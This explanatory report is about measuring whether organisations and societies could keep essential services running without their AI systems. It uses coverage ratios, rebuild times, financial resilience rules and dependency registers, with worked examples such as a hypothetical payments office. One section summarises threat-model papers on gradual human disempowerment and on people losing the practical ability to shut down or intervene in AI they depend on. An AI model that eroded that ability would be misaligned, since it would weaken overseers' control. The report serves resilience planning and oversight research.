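# Measuring a society's ability to operate without its AI systems

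## What it means for a society to manage without its AI

Residual human capacity is how much of a service people could deliver, and how well, using present staff, skills and non-AI tools, if the AI that now does part of the work were gone. Organisations that hand work to AI often let go of the people, procedures and equipment that did it before. A society could therefore keep the legal right to switch off its AI but lose the practical ability, because its hospitals or payment systems would no longer run properly. No country appears to publish a measure of residual human capacity. Parts of one exist in business continuity planning (how organisations prepare to keep working through a disruption), in resilience rules for banks and infrastructure, and in research from 2025 and 2026, but much of the rest has only been proposed.

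A New York hospital shows the problem on a small scale. Until July 2026, twelve nurses at Montefiore, which has three campuses in the Bronx, did utilization review, which meant reading patients' files to check that care was medically necessary and covered by insurance so that the hospital would be paid. On May 28, human resources wrote to all twelve that their positions would end in 45 days. The nurses' union, NYSNA, said in *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) that Montefiore was replacing them with AI-powered software. Montefiore disputes this. According to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026), a senior vice president called the union's version "inaccurate and misleading", a spokesperson described the technology as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork, and one nurse recalled managers saying that the product, made by Datavant, was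 not AI. Datavant calls it an AI platform on its website, as The Real News pointed out. The nurses had first accepted the tool to help with a backlog from a strike. When case numbers returned to normal, the hospital told them to keep using it, and a few months later all twelve lost their jobs.

If Montefiore later wanted to stop using the software, perhaps after a run of wrong decisions, nobody would prevent it, contract terms aside. But it would need nurses who know the work. Marilyn Shuler, one of the twelve, had spent six years in that department and 39 at the hospital. Some of her colleagues may still work there, since the letter offered to look for other posts for them, and for the first year or two they could perhaps take up the work again. After that, the hospital would have to train a whole department from scratch. The dispute over what to call the product doesn't change this, though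 it would make AI systems harder to count.

Replacing people can also be a good decision. In 2023 a Swedish breast-screening service replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram with an AI system. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reports that the share of exams leading to a recall then fell from 2.8% to 2.5%, while the cancer detection rate rose. If the AI became unavailable, the remaining radiologist could still read every image, so the volume would hold up, but the quality would probably drop below that of the old double reading. Going back to two readers would be hard because, according to Healthcare in Europe, a shortage of breast radiologists was the reason for trying AI. The trial hospital invites 80,000 women a year and at least three-quarters attend, so radiologists would have to do some 60,000 more readings a year.

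### Outage, provider switch, withdrawal

"We could manage without the AI" can mean that a service would survive an *outage*, an unplanned and temporary loss of the system. It can also mean that the organisation could make a *provider switch*, replacing one AI supplier with another, or that people could run the service permanently after a *withdrawal*, the deliberate and lasting removal of the system.

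A hypothetical payments office shows the difference between an outage, a provider switch and a withdrawal. Its AI software screens 10,000 payments a day for fraud, and four employees check the few that it flags. One morning the software fails. The staff hold back everything that can wait, check the largest payments themselves and stay late. The next day the software comes back and works through the queue. The office got through the outage partly because the AI was there afterwards to clear the backlog. A provider switch might go just as smoothly if the office had built its systems to accept a second supplier's model, and the staff would have no extra payments to check. After a withdrawal, the staff would have 10,000 new payments to screen every day, and if each of them can check 100 a day, they would get through only 400.

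The results can also differ in the other direction. An office with forty former screeners now in other jobs around the company might handle a withdrawal quite well with six months' notice, but if the system failed on a Monday morning, none of the forty would be in place to take over. A hospital whose staff can work by hand may still need a year to change suppliers if its current supplier built the system to order.

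Organisations get far more experience of outages than of withdrawals. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Outage Shows AI Is Straining the Digital Stack* treats a series of recent outages as a sign of structural weakness in the systems that commerce depends on. During such outages, people mostly learn to wait for the service to return. Switching providers gets attention because it is often the only protection available. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on operational resilience, recommends exit planning for AI dependencies that have no possible fallback and, where feasible, an interface that lets a firm replace one provider with another. This is a sensible precaution against a supplier going bankrupt, but it doesn't help if the reason for stopping applies to every supplier, as a legal ban or a flaw common to all the leading models would.

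Losing AI also differs from losing computing in general. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, says that a hospital whose systems are down may lose medication records, test results, scheduling, supply-chain tools and networked medical devices. A doctor quoted by Fortune (2024) recalled a cyberattack that forced staff to update patient records by hand and left cardiologists unable to review electrocardiograms. When only the AI is gone, the databases and telephones still work. A *manual fallback* therefore means delivering the service with people and non-AI tools, which may include ordinary computers.

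In most respects, then, losing the AI is milder than a computer outage, but it can be worse in one. Nurses who switch to paper charts are doing the same nursing as the day before with slower tools, whereas a department that has left its judgements to AI still has its other tools but may have nobody who has made those judgements recently. A hospital's plan for computer downtime could include a paper form for every drug round and have no instructions on who reviews the insurance cases.

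### The vocabulary of business continuity

Continuity planners start with a service and then identify the systems it depends on. An *essential service* is one whose loss would seriously harm the public (UK bank rules call a firm's own version an "important business service"). Utilization review is probably not one by itself, but the patient care it helps pay for is. The *minimum service level* is the share of normal output below which harm becomes unacceptable. An *impact tolerance* is the longest or largest disruption to a service that someone has judged bearable. That judgement has to be made in advance, because afterwards people are tempted to call whatever happened bearable.

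The tolerable length of an AI outage can differ greatly within one building. A hospital's insurance reviews can wait a few days, although payment will be late, but its heart monitoring cannot. Wilkins (2026), in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*, reported that a hospital in Springfield, Ohio, is phasing out dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms and alert staff in an emergency. The hospital describes the replacement as technology that brings information closer to the bedside, while Wilkins calls it AI. If it failed, whoever was already on the ward would have to take over within minutes.

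*Recovery time* is the time between losing a service and having it back at its minimum level, by whatever means. For an outage the means is usually the AI's return, so a short recovery time may reveal nothing about people. Two further quantities deal with them directly. The *coverage ratio* is the output achievable without AI divided by the minimum service level:

coverage ratio = output achievable without AI ÷ minimum service level

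If the ratio is below 1, the organisation cannot meet the minimum. If the payments office needs to screen at least 4,000 payments a day, its ratio is 400 ÷ 4,000, or 0.1. *Rebuild time* is the time needed to recruit, train and equip enough people to bring the ratio back to 1. The office would need 36 more screeners. If finding and training them took eight months, that would be its rebuild time, even though its recovery time in last week's outage was a day.

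All of this assumes that the fallback exists. *The AI Resilience Gap* calls a fallback "fictional" when a firm has documented a manual path but has shut down the old process or let it wither. By that paper's standard, human oversight protects a service only if the human path has staff who can still work without the AI and who practice doing so often enough. An opinion piece in American Banker raises the same doubt about whether today's bank staff could operate manual routes at scale. Banks' continuity plans list manual reviews and fallback queues in detail, but banks have cut back many of the older manual routes as they streamlined their work around AI. A fictional fallback need not involve dishonesty, since the plan may have been accurate when it was written.

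### Why writers have called for a measure

Any well-run firm has commercial reasons to find out whether it could survive an outage. The reason to measure a whole society is a larger worry about who will control it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power or anyone planning it. People influence these systems partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on them. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to represent them, and a firm that needs workers has to pay them, which in turn makes them customers. Once AI can do the work better or more cheaply, states and firms depend less on people. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, and companies made rich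 by automation can use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a task looks likely to be automated, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in the skill, even before software takes over. They call this anticipatory disinvestment. The lack of skilled people then becomes a further reason to automate. If this is right, residual human capacity can begin to fall while every post is still filled, and a count of jobs lost to AI would miss the start of the decline.

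Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. None of these measures would show whether people could run a given service with the AI off. Measuring residual human capacity would show this, but it covers only a small part of their concern. For example, a country might keep enough nurses to staff every ward without AI and still have laws too complex for any citizen to follow.

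*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* and one other scenario, points out that such accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair objection to a forecast of permanent human disempowerment. It is a weaker objection to measuring what people can still do, since Montefiore's twelve posts are gone whether or not AI keeps improving.

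*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses this subject in relation to shutting systems down. It argues that an organisation may retain legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Being able to stop a system is thus different from being able to manage without it, and a successful test of a shutdown button is evidence only of the first. In the paper's analysis, the capacity to intervene depends on whether people can locate the process, observe what it does, act with authority and isolate its parts. It also depends on how far important functions rely on the process and whether an independent fallback exists. The paper doesn't quantify any of these factors, but measures of residual human capacity could help quantify the last two.

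According to the same paper, delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, and failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible. A country with a coverage ratio of 0.1 and a rebuild time of eight months is in a bad position but can get out of it. The same ratio would be much more alarming if nobody were left to train the new staff.

Everyone in this debate can accept that people don't need to be able to do everything themselves. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes "governable dependence" as the aim, meaning dependence that people can observe, that suits the role, and that preserves the human abilities the role still requires. The paper leaves open which abilities those are.

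### Inputs, exercises and outcomes

Evidence about residual human capacity varies in how much it leaves to assumption. An *input indicator* records what an organisation has, such as staff, licences, equipment and written plans. These figures are easy to collect, and many organisations already hold them. But *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study of automation in accounting, warns that workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge the loss of skill, so a firm can report in good faith that it has a full complement of qualified people even if their skills have eroded. Input indicators are more reliable when they show that capacity is missing. For example, if an office has no screeners, it is clear without a test that the office cannot screen.

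An *exercise result* comes from an AI-off exercise, a planned test in which a team delivers its service with the AI disabled while someone measures the output. This lets evaluators observe the team's skill instead of guessing at it. The conditions are still easy, however, because staff usually know the date, and they know the test will end. A team that gets through 72 hours, the length one proposal suggests, may have relied on overtime and postponed maintenance.

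An *observed outcome* is what happened when a system really went away. It is the strongest evidence because nobody could pick an easy day or stop when things went badly. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT services firm whose managers discontinued its fixed-assets accounting software, which tracked the equipment the company owned and its value. The software was conventional automation rather than modern AI. It had seemed to work well, and the damage to employees' skills became apparent when it was gone. *AI Debris* (2026) argues more generally that organisations often expect human ability to return by itself once a system goes, but may instead lack skilled staff and knowledge that nobody wrote down.

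An outcome is strong evidence only about the kind of loss that produced it. A three-week exercise would reveal more than a real two-hour outage about how a service would fare after its AI was withdrawn. Outcomes also tend to arrive late, when the skills have already been lost. Sienicki and Sienicki note that scaling up the results of recovery exercises or local incidents requires assumptions about which resources would survive and which dependencies organisations share. For example, a hospital that loses its AI can borrow nurses from a nearby hospital only if that hospital has not lost the same system on the same day.

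## Choosing the services to protect and the minimum each must deliver

The hypothetical payments office had a coverage ratio of 0.1 because its minimum was 4,000 payments a day. With a minimum of 400, the same four people would have given it a ratio of 1. A coverage ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the minimum was chosen. Continuity planners set the minimum using a *business impact analysis*, a study of what happens to the people who rely on a service when it stops. Financial regulators have based rules for banks and insurers on similar reasoning.

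### From a list of services to a minimum

The planners begin by listing services as an outsider would describe them. A bank's list would include "sending a payment" but not "fraud screening", since no customer goes to a bank for fraud screening. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, makes the same distinction in its supervisory statement SS1/21. An important business service must have identifiable users outside the firm, which excludes payroll, and must be narrower than a whole business line such as mortgages. Internal work still counts as part of the chain if the service can't run without it. In the PRA's example, a trade can't go ahead unless the risk management department clears it. Payments depend on fraud screening in the same way. A service that the public relies on can therefore depend on AI software doing a back-office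 job that the public has never heard of.

Next, the planners ask who would be hurt if the service stopped, and how badly, as time passes. If a bank's payments stop, hardly anyone notices in the first hour. By evening some wages have failed to arrive and a few house purchases have fallen through. By the third day small firms can't pay their suppliers, and after a week households without savings may be short of food. Harm tends to jump at deadlines like these. The planners should do the exercise for the worst day, perhaps the last working day of the month, because the tolerance has to hold at peak demand too.

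The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of the disruption at this stage. This is useful for AI because people could argue for years about whether anyone will ever withdraw a given system, and wages that don't arrive do the same damage whatever the reason.

Planners then have to decide when the harm becomes unacceptable. The PRA suggests assuming an outage of a certain length, judging its effects and, if they are bearable, considering a longer one. If five days without the service would put the country's financial stability at risk, the firm sets its impact tolerance at less than five days. Planners also need to separate harm from inconvenience. *Indicators of Harm* (2025), from the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers at Lloyd's of London, describes inconvenience as a short-term effect with no adverse financial impact, and includes cases where the customer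 has received compensation but "may still be unhappy". It suggests combining such descriptions with the percentage of customers or transactions affected.

To set a minimum service level, the planners repeat the questions for a service running at reduced capacity instead of one that has stopped completely. Suppose the payments office finds that 4,000 of its 10,000 daily payments must go out the same day, while the other 6,000 can wait three days. Its minimum is then 4,000 a day, or 40% of normal output. The PRA allows firms to express a tolerance as a percentage of normal capacity below which the service must not fall for a stated period.

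The last step is to choose which services to protect, since nobody can test everything. The PRA expects "a relatively short list". *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, lists factors to consider, including how many clients use the service, how vulnerable they are, how urgently they need it and whether they could get it from someone else. Planners should be careful with that last factor, because a customer whose bank has lost its AI can move to a competitor only if the competitor wasn't using the same model.

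These choices involve judgement, and the organisation making them has an interest in setting a low minimum. One safeguard is to ask the people who would lose the service. A Bank of England official quoted in PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience* called for "greater engagement than we have seen thus far" between the firms that run payment infrastructure, their participants and the wider market when they set tolerances.

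### What the financial rules require

UK regulators introduced impact tolerances in a 2018 discussion paper, according to The Investment Association's *Impact Tolerances* (2021). Since March 2022, firms have had to name their important business services and set a tolerance for each. They had until March 2025 to make sure they could stay within those tolerances in "severe but plausible" disruptions. Every tolerance must include a length of time, and firms can add other measures, such as the number or value of interrupted transactions.

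A firm that answers to both regulators may have more than one tolerance for the same service, because the PRA considers the firm's soundness, insurance policyholders and financial stability, while the FCA also considers harm to customers. In an example from the PRA, a firm that holds securities for asset managers judges that customers would suffer after six hours of disruption and that its own survival would be in question after eight. The firm can concentrate on the six-hour limit if it can show that doing so also covers the eight-hour one.

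Both regulators require firms to map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information needed to deliver each service. Firms review the map at least once a year. They must also test whether they could stay within the tolerance, which they may do on paper, by simulation or on live systems. The FCA suggests scenarios such as corrupted data, lost technology, a failed supplier and the absence of key people. The PRA wants some tests that the firm expects to fail, because managers and supervisors learn from them where the limit is. Firms record the results in a written self-assessment, which the board approves. The FCA can ask to see it, and expects a firm to report any tolerance it fails to meet. Firms don't have to publish any of this, so an outsider who wanted to add up the capacity of a whole banking system would have to get the records from the regulators.

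Both regulators set the result a firm must achieve and let it choose the means, without asking for a manual fallback. A bank could therefore meet its payments tolerance with trained clerks, a second AI supplier or an older program that follows fixed rules, though only the clerks would give it much residual human capacity. The maps could still be useful, since a bank that has to list the people each service needs may discover that it no longer employs them. The scenario about key people is less useful than it sounds, because in it the staff are missing but the technology still works.

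Two other passages are relevant to AI, although they don't mention it. Both regulators tell firms to consider what happens when several services fail together because they share resources. A bank may well use one model for fraud checks, customer service and loan decisions, and its fallback plans for all three may rely on the same spare employees. The PRA also accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason for a firm to be outside its tolerance, since resilience can take time to improve under those conditions. A bank that is handing its back office to AI agents could try to use this to justify staying outside its tolerance for quite a while.

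The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, focuses on technology. It requires financial firms to identify their "critical or important functions", document the computer systems and suppliers behind them, and carry out a business impact analysis. Firms must also test their continuity plans at least once a year and report major technology incidents to the authorities. A function can count as critical because of the consequences if the firm stopped performing it or performed it defectively, so the definition could cover work done by an AI that still runs but makes mistakes. For critical functions that depend on an outside technology supplier, the firm needs an exit plan for moving the work to another supplier or bringing it in-house. The firm could then give the work to its own staff or its own AI, so the Act permits a human fallback but doesn't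 require one.

The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from the main financial centres agree common standards, published its *Principles for Operational Resilience* in March 2021. Under the principles, which have no legal force until national authorities adopt them, a bank should name its critical operations, set a tolerance for disruption, map the people and systems involved, run continuity exercises and report to its board. Protiviti's *U.K. Supervisory Authorities, Basel Committee Refine Resilience Expectations* (2022) describes them as a refinement of the Committee's earlier guidance. As in the EU, a bank may plan to take a supplier's work back in-house, and the principles don't say that people must do that work.

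In all these regimes each firm sets its own tolerance. For payments, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks after the stability of the whole financial system, has set one for everybody. In March 2021 it decided that the system should be able to make critical payments by the end of the day they are due. This is probably the closest existing model for a national minimum service level. Because the tolerance is a deadline rather than a fixed number of hours, a failure at four in the afternoon leaves much less time to recover than one at nine in the morning.

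The FPC revised the tolerance in March 2023. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2023), the tolerance now takes account of cases where rushing to recover by the deadline would do more damage than missing it, and cases where firms can't restore their service until a third party has recovered. It previously focused on cyberattacks but now covers all operational disruptions. Firms whose failure could threaten financial stability should consider it when they set their own payment tolerances, and should plan, prepare, test and invest for cases where they will miss the deadline. They use their own maps and report through the PRA and FCA regimes.

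The revision drew on a 2022 stress test of damaged payment data. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* reports that firms should soften the effects of a disruption, for instance by giving customers credit, as well as prepare another method of delivering a payment. Credit might serve a household well through a three-day outage, but it would not show whether people could process the payments, and the FPC leaves open whether the other method involves people.

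None of these rules was specifically about AI. On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), an AI framework for the examiners who inspect banks. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence. It tells examiners to judge a use of AI by its possible consequences rather than its technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

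Section 2.10 of the OCC's framework covers operational resilience. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank "may document and test" how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system, carry on and recover, at least for its more consequential or autonomous uses. These arrangements may cover fallback processes, as well as the bank's own AI and outside agents that deal with it. The law firm notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations and contains no enforceable requirements. It does not oblige a bank to name services, map them, set tolerances or keep people who can work without the AI. Its practical effect will depend on whether examiners ask about fallbacks and whether they accept a written plan as an answer.

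### When the AI keeps answering but gets worse

A tolerance set in hours of downtime covers only failures that stop the service. An AI system can also keep running at full speed while giving more wrong answers, perhaps because of a faulty update or because the world has changed since its training, and none of that time counts as downtime. According to American Banker, banks often use AI to filter and rank large volumes of activity before staff see them. If the filter deteriorates, staff may see fewer cases and not realize that it is missing some.

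Suppose 50 of the payments office's 10,000 daily payments are fraudulent and the AI normally stops 45 of them. After a bad update, it stops only 20. The software is still available 100% of the time, but 25 more frauds get through each day, or 175 a week. A complete failure would have been safer in one respect, because the staff would have known about it and held back the payments they couldn't check.

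The PRA provides part of the remedy. It says that a service running with "insufficient integrity" is outside its tolerance, and that continuing can do more harm than stopping, for example when the firm can't be sure of its data. The FCA likewise lets a firm resume a degraded service only if the benefits outweigh the harm of staying closed. But each firm has to decide for itself how degraded a service can get before it should stop, and a firm that has never set a numerical limit will have trouble deciding during an incident.

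A *correctness threshold* sets how accurate a service must be to count as working. The payments office could count its screening as down whenever it stops fewer than 80% of frauds or wrongly blocks more than 2% of honest payments. It needs both conditions because a system that blocked every payment would stop every fraud. After the bad update, the AI stops 40% of frauds, so the service is down by this definition even though the software is running. The disruption should be measured from when quality fell below the threshold, not from when somebody noticed. If the update went in on Monday morning and an employee spotted the problem on Thursday morning, the disruption had lasted three days by then.

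Checking a random sample of payments by hand would be nearly useless for detecting that the system had got worse, because a sample of 100 would contain, on average, only 0.5 fraudulent payments. The office would do better to test the system with 200 invented fraudulent payments. A working system should stop about 180 and the damaged one about 80, a difference too large to be chance. This test would catch a bad update quickly, but it might miss a decline caused by fraudsters changing their methods, since the invented payments would resemble the old frauds. The office would have to wait for customer complaints to detect that kind of decline.

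The threshold has to apply to people as well. If former screeners who haven't done the job for two years took the same test and caught 140 of the 200 frauds, they would score 70%, and under the office's rule none of their output would count towards the coverage ratio. That may be too strict for an emergency. The managers could decide beforehand that 65% is acceptable for three days, and record that decision with their reasons. But they shouldn't hold the AI to a standard of correctness while measuring people by volume alone. In the Swedish breast-screening service, that would hide any extra cancers that a lone radiologist missed.

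### Hours, three days, a month or for good

Anyone planning a fallback needs to know both how long the public can go without the service and how long the AI will be unavailable. If payments can stop for a day at most and the AI is unavailable for a month, people have to take over within a day and keep payments running for the rest of the month.

In the version of the payments office example with forty former screeners in other jobs around the company, suppose an up-to-date call-out list gets all forty to their desks within the hour. With the four current employees, that makes 44 people, each of whom can screen 100 payments in an ordinary day and meets the correctness threshold.

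If the AI fails at nine and returns at one, the office hardly needs staff to take over, because no payment is due before evening and the software can clear the morning's queue when it comes back. An outage of a few hours therefore provides almost no evidence about human capacity in this service, although it would provide a great deal in a heart-monitoring unit.

For an absence of 72 hours, the office asks everyone to work long days, which raises output to 125 payments each per day, or 5,500 in total. The daily minimum is 4,000, so the coverage ratio is about 1.4. The staff use the spare capacity to work through the payments that can wait. The office exceeds the minimum but still finishes with a backlog of 13,500, because 30,000 payments arrive in the three days and the staff screen 16,500.

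If the AI returns at that point, it clears the backlog and the payments go out on time. If it doesn't, the staff can just keep up on the fourth day, when they must screen the last of the first day's waiting payments along with that day's urgent ones. On the fifth day, all 6,000 of the second day's waiting payments fall due on top of 4,000 urgent ones. The office can screen only 5,500, so it sends 4,500 late. The minimum of 4,000 a day was correct only while the other payments could wait. Over a longer period, the office must screen 10,000 payments a day, as many as arrive.

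Over a month, the staff can't keep up the long days either. Tired people work more slowly and miss more, and if their results drop below the correctness threshold, the extra hours add nothing. Some will be ill or on holiday, so perhaps 40 of the 44 are at work on a given day. They also have to resume jobs they could put off for three days, such as updating the list of known fraudsters' accounts and helping customers whose payments they blocked by mistake. If this work takes a tenth of their time, each screens 90 payments a day and the office screens 3,600, a coverage ratio of 0.36. Skipping it would raise the ratio for a week or two, but the screening would then get worse because the list would be out of date.

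If the AI is never coming back, the forty can't stay, because their own departments need them. That leaves the original four, who would screen about 320 payments a day, with the same allowance for absence and upkeep.

| AI absent for | Payments the office must screen each day | Payments its staff can screen each day | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours | None before the AI returns | Not needed | Not meaningful |
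| 72 hours | 4,000 | 5,500 | 1.4 |
| A month | 10,000 once waiting payments fall due | About 3,600 | 0.36 |
| Indefinitely | 10,000 | About 320 | 0.03 |

The duration also changes the rebuild time. Against a minimum of 4,000 payments a day, the office seemed to need 36 more screeners. To handle 10,000 a day permanently, with allowances for absence and upkeep, it would need about 124 in all, or 120 more than it has. It could reduce that number by letting small payments through unscreened. If those made up half the total and the office judged the extra fraud bearable, the minimum would fall to 5,000 a day. Managers can legitimately make that choice in a business impact analysis, provided they make it before they see the coverage ratio.

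A coverage ratio should therefore come with the duration it assumes. A 72-hour figure is useful to a firm worried about outages, and the firm can realistically test it. For a society that wants to know whether it could withdraw its AI, a month is probably the shortest period worth reporting, because by then overtime and postponed work no longer hide the shortage of staff. Few organisations would agree to run without their AI for a month as a test. They could do it for three days and estimate the rest, if they recorded how many hours people worked, how much work was waiting at the end and which jobs nobody had done.

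## Finding where AI is used and what could replace it

The payments office could work out its coverage ratio because it knew that one program screened its payments and that four employees could do some of the same work. Large organisations often don't know this at first. Much of their AI may be inside software they bought for another purpose, and they have to find it before they can measure anything. They can do this with a *dependency register*, which lists the AI that each service relies on, who supplies it and what could replace it.

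### Tracing a service step by step

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Jonathan Shelby of the University of Oxford recommends organising the register by service and listing every AI component each service uses, whether the firm built it, bought it inside another product or gets it from an outside company as a model service. Planners need to know what would stop working without AI, and a list of AI contracts, though quicker to compile, would only show what the firm pays for.

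To build the register, planners can follow a single case through the service from beginning to end and find out at each step who or what does the work. They should do this alongside the staff, because written procedures are often out of date. When they come to an AI component, they record its supplier, the suppliers behind that supplier, and the route the work would take without AI. For the payments office, the result might look like this:

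| Step | AI component | Supplier, and the suppliers behind it | Route without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer orders a payment | None | None | No change |
| The office screens it for fraud | Screening model | Fraud-software firm; model from developer A; servers from cloud company B | Staff screen 100 payments each a day |
| Staff check a flagged payment | Automatic summary of the account's history | Case-file software firm; model from developer A; servers from cloud company C | Staff read the history themselves |
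| The office releases or blocks it | None | None | No change |
| A customer disputes a block | Chatbot that gives the first answer | Chatbot firm; model from developer D; servers from cloud company B | Staff answer the telephone |

Two of the office's steps depend on developer A's model, although the office has no contract with that company. If the model fails, staff have to screen payments by hand without the summaries they normally use. The figure of 100 payments per person per day may then be too high, because it may have been measured while the summaries were working. If reading the history doubles the time each check takes, each person can screen only 50 payments a day, and the office's capacity drops from 400 a day to 200.

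### What registers miss

Shelby says that this kind of mapping is often incomplete because firms catalogue whole services, while AI tends to enter at a lower level. A supplier includes it in a product, or a team connects a model to its own workflow without telling whoever keeps the catalogue. The people who know about AI and the people who plan for disruptions also tend to work in different departments and rarely share records. A firm may therefore have checked a model for accuracy and fairness without finding out which service would stop if the model stopped working.

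AI inside bought software is hard to spot because a supplier can add it in a routine update, with no new contract for anyone to review. The supplier may also not call it AI, or may call it AI when the customer doesn't, as happened at Montefiore. Planners can avoid disputes over what counts as AI by recording every step at which software makes a judgement that a person used to make. The list will include some ordinary programs, but unnecessary entries do little harm.

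The suppliers behind a firm's direct supplier are even harder to identify. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that in a Bank of England and FCA survey of UK financial firms, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. Many firms could probably fill in the third column of the register only by asking their suppliers, and they would have to keep asking because an outside model's version can change without notice.

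Staff may also use AI without permission. An employee who pastes customers' complaints into a free chatbot leaves no trace in the purchasing records, or in the network logs if they use a personal phone. Staff are more likely to answer honestly in an anonymous questionnaire than when a manager asks. Unreported use makes the register most misleading when the employee is part of the fallback. Suppose a former fraud screener, now in another department, has got used to asking a chatbot what an odd pattern of payments might mean. The planners would list that person as a non-AI route and discover their mistake when all AI was withdrawn.

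### Shelby's matrix

A large firm's register could have far more entries than anyone can examine closely. To decide which ones need attention, Shelby proposes a "criticality-substitutability matrix". *Criticality* is how much the AI contributes to an important business service, and how badly its failure would eat into the service's impact tolerance. The matrix uses only two levels, high and low. *Substitutability* is how easily the firm could continue the service if it lost the AI or the AI got worse, and it has three classes:

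- A dependency is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- It is *degradable* if the service could fall back, within its impact tolerance, on a reduced or non-AI path such as a manual process or a program that follows fixed rules.
- It is *irreducible* if there is no viable fallback, so that losing the AI means losing the service.

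Combining criticality and substitutability gives four tiers:

| Tier | Criticality | Class | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Get assurance about the provider's resilience, plan an exit, tell the board, and work to make the AI replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running with the AI impaired or removed, and rehearse the fallback regularly |
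| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain and monitor it, in case critical services start to rely on it |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply standard monitoring and change control |

The description of tier 4 leaves out dependencies that are degradable and of low criticality, but they presumably belong there too.

In one of Shelby's examples, a firm monitors transactions with a machine-learning model that replaced a rules engine, a program that checks payments against fixed rules. If the firm has shut down the rules engine and has no other non-AI path, the model is irreducible and belongs in tier 1. The firm could move the model out of tier 1 by keeping a maintained set of rules in reserve. It would still need people to update the rules as fraudsters change their methods, and to check the payments that the rules flag. If the old rules flagged 600 payments a day and the staff could check 400, the backlog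 would grow by 200 a day.

His other main example is an AI assistant that answers customers' first questions. The assistant is highly critical, but the firm still has a contact centre with enough staff to handle the volume, so the dependency is degradable and belongs in tier 2. Shelby thinks the main danger is that the firm will be tempted to cut the contact centre below the size the fallback requires, which would move the assistant towards tier 1 without anyone noticing.

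An invented example shows how this could happen unnoticed. Suppose a bank has decided that it must answer at least 6,000 of its 12,000 daily enquiries the same day. When it introduces the assistant, it keeps 200 agents, who can each answer 40 enquiries a day. Without the assistant they could answer 8,000, a coverage ratio of 1.33. The bank then stops replacing agents who leave, and four leave each month. After a year, the remaining 152 agents could answer 6,080 enquiries, just above the minimum. A month later, 148 agents could answer 5,920, and the ratio is 0.99. After three years it is 0.37. The ratio falls because of staffing alone, even if the software stays the same or the assistant improves.

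A bank that updated its register only when it changed its software would still list the assistant in tier 2. The bank should therefore record a minimum headcount next to the fallback, in this case 150, and have whoever approves staff cuts check that minimum first.

### A second supplier leaves the dependence in place

Under the matrix's definitions, cutting the contact centre puts the assistant in tier 1 only if the bank has no other supplier. If the bank could install a competitor's assistant in an acceptable time, the dependency is substitutable and stays in tier 2, even if the bank has dismissed every human agent. The bank could meet every tier 2 requirement, rehearse the change of supplier twice a year and carry it out perfectly, and still be unable to answer its customers if it had to stop using AI.

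This is reasonable in a matrix that Shelby designed to help firms survive disruption. If a supplier goes bankrupt, a competitor's product may well be a better fallback than human agents who are out of practice. But the tiers can't measure residual human capacity, because "substitutable" includes switching to another AI provider. Anyone who counted the tier 1 dependencies in a country's banks to see how well the country could manage without AI would get too favourable an answer. The count would even improve as the market for AI models became more competitive, whatever happened to the staff.

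Recording the two kinds of replacement separately solves this problem. For the bank's assistant, the register might record that another supplier could take over within two weeks, and that people could answer 5,920 enquiries a day for three days. The two entries would show that the bank is fairly safe from a supplier's failure but slightly short of what it would need for even a brief period without AI. Quantities are also more useful than a class, because having 148 agents and having none would both be classed as failing to meet the tolerance. Shelby suggests that a later version of the matrix could score substitutability by the effort and time a replacement would take, but a single score for both kinds of replacement would bring the problem back.

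### Fictional fallbacks

The column for the non-AI route is the easiest to fill in and the least reliable, because it may list fallbacks that nobody could carry out. A plan may send calls to branches that the bank has since closed, or rely on a rules engine whose licence has lapsed. It may also name agents who joined after the AI assistant was introduced and have dealt only with the unusual enquiries the assistant passed on.

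Firms routinely cite human oversight as their protection against AI failure. If that oversight turns out to be fictional, Shelby argues, they should treat this as a major finding and reclassify the dependency as irreducible. In a critical service, that moves it from tier 2 to tier 1. A register that nobody has checked will therefore contain too few tier 1 entries, and the error will probably be largest where firms automated earliest, because the old process has had the most time to decay.

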